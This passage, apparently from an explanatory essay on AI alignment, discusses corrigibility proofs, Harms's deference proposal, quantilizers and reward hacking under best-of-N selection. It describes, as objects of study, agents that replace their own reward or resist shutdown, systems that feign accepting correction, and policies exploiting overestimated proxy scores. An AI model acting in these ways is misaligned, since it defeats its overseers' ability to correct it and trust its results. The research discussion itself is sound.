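*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that can permanently replace their own reward with a constant more than twice as high as anything they could normally receive, and that receive nothing once someone has switched them off. It proves that no single reward can make an agent that maximises its total reward meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every such environment. This includes a reward for deference, because the agent could replace that too. The theorem therefore rules out the simplest way to formalise Harms's proposal, which is to have an agent maximise a reward for deference. It doesn't rule out the proposal as a whole, since Harms wants a system whose goal is deference itself, and Turner's argument suggests that training on a reward needn't produce a system whose goal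 is the reward.

Harms said in the interview that there had been almost no experiments on corrigibility as he understands it. He suggested a benchmark of short scenarios that a single researcher could write. He would also train systems by putting them in situations where someone tries to modify them, because a system can easily learn to say that it accepts correction without actually accepting it.

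The most serious objection is that a perfectly deferential system would help bad people do bad things. Harms agrees that this is a big worry, and his partial answer is that the system should defer to a particular person or group, not necessarily to whoever is typing. If a company were in charge and a customer asked for a bioweapon, the system would refuse because the weapon could kill the people the system works for. However, the company itself could still use the system to harm others.

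The cancer instruction would then be a request that people could withdraw. The system would work on a cure for as long as the people in charge wanted one, tell them what it planned, and check with them before doing anything drastic. If they approved trials on people who hadn't consented, its goal would give it no reason to object.

### Optimising less

A designer can also leave the goal as it is and limit how hard the system pursues it. Stopping early can prevent any fall in the true objective, but Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward. KL penalties can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Under Goldilocks' Law, from Marklund and colleagues, some proxy and level of pressure will do good, but the law gives no way to find them.

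Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed another kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would probably take. It ranks them by proxy score and picks at random from the top few per cent.

The 1,000 power-grid plans used to explain Goldilocks' Law, where the disastrous plan has the highest proxy score, can also illustrate how a quantilizer works.

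| Picks from the top | Chance of the disastrous plan | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.78 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −1 |

The best result here is better than the 0.72 the same plans gave with a KL penalty, though the penalty could do better in other examples. The designer still has to decide where to stop, as with early stopping.

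A quantilizer guarantees a limit on expected harm, whatever the proxy left out. Choosing from the top 10 per cent makes any action at most ten times as likely as in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large as under that distribution. Choosing from the top 1 per cent raises the limit to a hundred times. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit gets a higher expected proxy score.

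The guarantee is weaker if the distribution itself contains harmful plans. Medical researchers, for example, have sometimes run trials without consent. If one plan in 1,000 did so, and skipping consent always raised the score, a quantilizer choosing from the top 1 per cent could pick such a plan one time in ten. The guarantee also weakens when the system makes a series of separate choices, because the increases in risk multiply. Three choices from the top 10 per cent can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely as it would be under the original distribution. MIRI accepts that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

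*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied systems that control robots by generating several possible actions and taking the one with the highest score. The more actions a system generated, the more it favoured those with overestimated scores. The study tested a remedy that spread the choice over several high-scoring actions, so that one overestimate couldn't determine it. It cites earlier work in which this approach reduced reward hacking in language models.

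The cautious selection rule in *From Curiosity to Caution* kept accuracy rising on school maths problems. It subtracts points from answers unlike the model's usual ones, which the reward model scores least reliably. If the deduction is always at least as large as the reward model's overestimate, a bad answer can't win because the reward model overrated it. But the rule also subtracts points from unusual answers that are good.

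Quantilizers have the same drawback, which matters a great deal for curing cancer. A quantilizer that chose among plans medical researchers might propose would almost never give people tumours, but it would also be very unlikely to find a cure that hardly any researcher would think of. If one proposal in a billion contained that cure, choosing from the top 1 per cent would raise the chance of picking it to at most one in ten million.
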